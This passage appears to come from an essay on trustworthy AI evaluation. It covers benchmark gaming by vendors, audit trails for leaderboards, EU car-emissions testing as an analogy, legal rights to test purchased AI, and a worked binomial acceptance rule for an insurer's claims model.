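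The two tests agree less well on which tools are best. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 11 tools by the share of comments that were useful, the correlation between the two tests' rankings was 0.69, with an uncertainty range of 0.12 to 0.94. When they also counted the problems the tools missed, the rankings did not agree reliably.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the live test resists gaming because a vendor would have to change how real programmers behave on a large scale. The test does prevent vendors from using memorised answers, since the code has not been written yet, but a vendor could still tune its tool to make safe, easy suggestions that programmers accept without much thought. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their internal checks would miss such a bias, so they also compare the results with experts' judgements.

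### Publishing more than the score

Disclosure can help readers correct for an inflated score, although it does not prevent the inflation. On the Arena, for example, knowing how many private versions a developer tested would help readers interpret its score. The strictest disclosure rule requires developers to register each model before the test and the organiser to publish every result. The Arena does this only for public models.

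Ganhotra proposes a wider rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, the publisher would report

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any details the tests require that the task descriptions leave out
- what the publisher did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

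The same would apply to a company's internal benchmarks. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team because a vendor's slides show a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified, without knowing that the benchmark's makers have disowned it. An audit trail would at least show that fact alongside the score.

Audits do find serious faults, as OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench did, but buyers might not read the results or know how far to discount a score. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which models did much better on programming questions resembling their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. A second score would show such a gap, but not how much of it came from leaks.

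An audit trail can also conflict with secrecy, because an organiser cannot explain what is wrong with a hidden question without revealing it. One compromise is to show hidden questions to an independent auditor and publish them once the test no longer uses them.

### Car emissions: a new laboratory test and a road test

European car regulation offers decades of evidence about fixed tests, because regulators can compare official results with what cars do on the road. Carmakers have to meet targets for carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions, which depend directly on how much fuel a car burns. The official figure comes from a laboratory test in which the car follows a set pattern of speeds called a driving cycle.

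Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more CO₂ on the road than their official figures from the old test cycle. For cars registered in 2016, the gap was about 37%. Both percentages come from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. A more realistic cycle began to replace the old one in September 2017.

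The two cycles overlapped for a while, which allows a fair comparison. In an earlier ICCT paper, Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) used fuel records from German drivers and found that the gap for 2018 cars was 32.7% under the old cycle and 7.7% under the new one. The gap under the new cycle then grew again, to 14.1% for 2022 cars.

Later estimates of the gap are higher, but they show it growing more slowly in recent years. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry meters that record their fuel use. Using data from about 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. The European Commission's estimates for 2021 were 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The new test cycle is clearly better than the old one, but the gap has still widened under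 it.

The gap also made progress look faster than it was. Dornoff and colleagues adjusted for the change of test cycle and found that official emissions from the cars in their data fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022. Emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%.

Regulators took a different approach to nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. Diesel cars had been emitting as much as four to seven times the laboratory limit on the road. From 2016, regulators required road tests of new diesel models with portable instruments, at first only for monitoring. According to the ICCT (2016), new models could then emit on the road at most 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre from September 2017, and 1.5 times from January 2020.

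Traffic, hills and weather vary between road tests, so a carmaker cannot tune an engine to one known pattern of speeds. The trips are not a strictly random sample, however, because the rules restrict which ones count. TU Dresden (2025) reports, from roadside measurements across Europe between 2013 and 2023, that the change finally brought diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions into line with the requirements. *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles*, which describes tests by the Commission's research centre, concludes that the rules forced carmakers to fit effective catalysts and particle filters.

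The contrast supports the view that tests work only when they are unpredictable, but the two problems also differed in difficulty. Carmakers could add a device that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, whereas no such device would cut a car's fuel use by a quarter.

Even a realistic driving cycle can mislead if it assumes the wrong mix of use. Official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids, for example, depend on a far too high estimate of how much people drive on electricity. Díaz and colleagues found that 2023 models emitted about five times their official figure. For 2024 models, the average was 145 grams per kilometre against an official 24, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The EU plans a correction in 2027, which carmakers want to cancel. A benchmark with the wrong proportions of easy and difficult insurance claims would have the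 same fault, and replacing its questions with new ones in the same proportions would not fix it.

The comparison with AI fails in four ways. A meter can measure a car's fuel use, but somebody has to judge whether a model settled a claim correctly. Next year's cars will be much the same as those on sale today, while a developer can change an online model overnight. Cars do one kind of work, so regulators can argue about what a typical journey is, but a general-purpose model has no typical task. Carmakers cannot refuse the test, whereas an AI vendor may ban testing in the contract.

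### The right to keep testing

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI system under a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school, which had its own experts on AI governance, got the restriction removed only in last-minute negotiations.

A US federal agency would have had stronger grounds for refusing the clause. April 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before use and to keep monitoring it afterwards. An independent reviewer within the agency must also check the agency's assessment of the system's likely effects. Contracts must allow agencies to carry out these duties. Companion guidance on purchasing calls for plans that define measurable outcomes and involve officials more actively in monitoring performance.

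Ho and colleagues argue that these duties belong to a much older body of law on performance measurement, evidence and procurement. They read this law as already giving governments the authority and a framework to demand continuing evaluation without a new AI statute. They want agencies to use pilots, randomised trials and regular quality checks instead of relying on a benchmark score at the time of purchase.

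The legal argument is persuasive, and a duty to monitor can catch changes that a test before purchase cannot. But agencies with the authority to test may lack the independence and resources to do it well, which Ho and colleagues identify as the main unsolved problems. An agency that has announced an AI programme may not want to find that it fails, and its own reviewers may feel the same pressure. The guidance they describe also does not specify how many cases to test or how many errors to allow. Private buyers do not have these legal duties, so they need to put the right to test in the contract.

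### A worked acceptance rule

Suppose an insurer wants a model that settles at least 90% of its claims correctly. It also wants the rate of serious errors, such as wrongly refusing a valid claim, to be below 1%. The contract could say:

1. The vendor finishes the model, prompts, tools and settings, and the insurer records the exact version.
2. The insurer then draws 1,000 claims at random from those that arrive afterwards, with no more than one per customer.
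3. Two assessors decide each claim without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles disagreements. The model has no access to their decisions or to the software that records its results.
4. The model passes if it makes no more than 79 errors, of which no more than three are serious.
5. The vendor has at most three attempts, each on new claims. Withdrawn attempts count, as do those by related companies.
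6. Any later change to the model requires a new test.

The limit of 79 errors comes from the binomial distribution. A model whose true error rate is exactly 10% makes 79 errors or fewer about 1.3% of the time. Over three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 4%, so the insurer keeps its 95% confidence. If the contract allowed 84 errors, the right limit for a single attempt, the chance over three attempts would be about 14%.

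The next table shows how the limit changes with the number of attempts and how this affects a vendor whose model is right 92% of the time. It leaves out the limit on serious errors.

| Attempts allowed | Errors allowed in 1,000 claims | Chance that the 92% model passes first time | Chance that it passes within the allowed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 81 | 58% | 82% |
| 3 | 79 | 48% | 86% |
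| 10 | 75 | 30% | 97% |

More attempts help a good vendor overall, but the insurer has to pay for more assessments. If each of the two assessors spends ten minutes on a claim, one attempt takes about 333 hours. The insurer could charge the vendor for repeats, which would also discourage a vendor with a weak model from retrying in the hope of passing by chance.

The limit of three serious errors works the same way. A model with a true serious-error rate of 1% has about a 1% chance of staying within the limit on one attempt, and about a 3% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. A model with a true rate of 0.2% stays within the limit about 86% of the time.

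This simple correction for retests is valid only because each attempt uses new claims, to which the vendor cannot have fitted the model. The insurer therefore does not need to hide the old claims or use a Ladder. If customers' privacy allows, it can show the vendor every claim the model got wrong so that the vendor can improve the model.

Competition between vendors raises the risk again. If ten vendors each get three attempts and every model is right exactly 90% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is about a third. That is a small problem if the winner is only just short of the standard. A model that is right 88% of the time has less than one chance in 10,000 of passing on any attempt. An insurer that is still worried can test the winner once more on new claims.

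After the purchase, the insurer can have assessors check 250 random claims each month and investigate if they find more than 30 errors. A model that still gets 8% of claims wrong would cause a false alarm about once in a hundred months. If its error rate rose to 15%, because the vendor had changed the model or a flood had changed the claims, the check would have about a 90% chance of detecting the increase in the first month.
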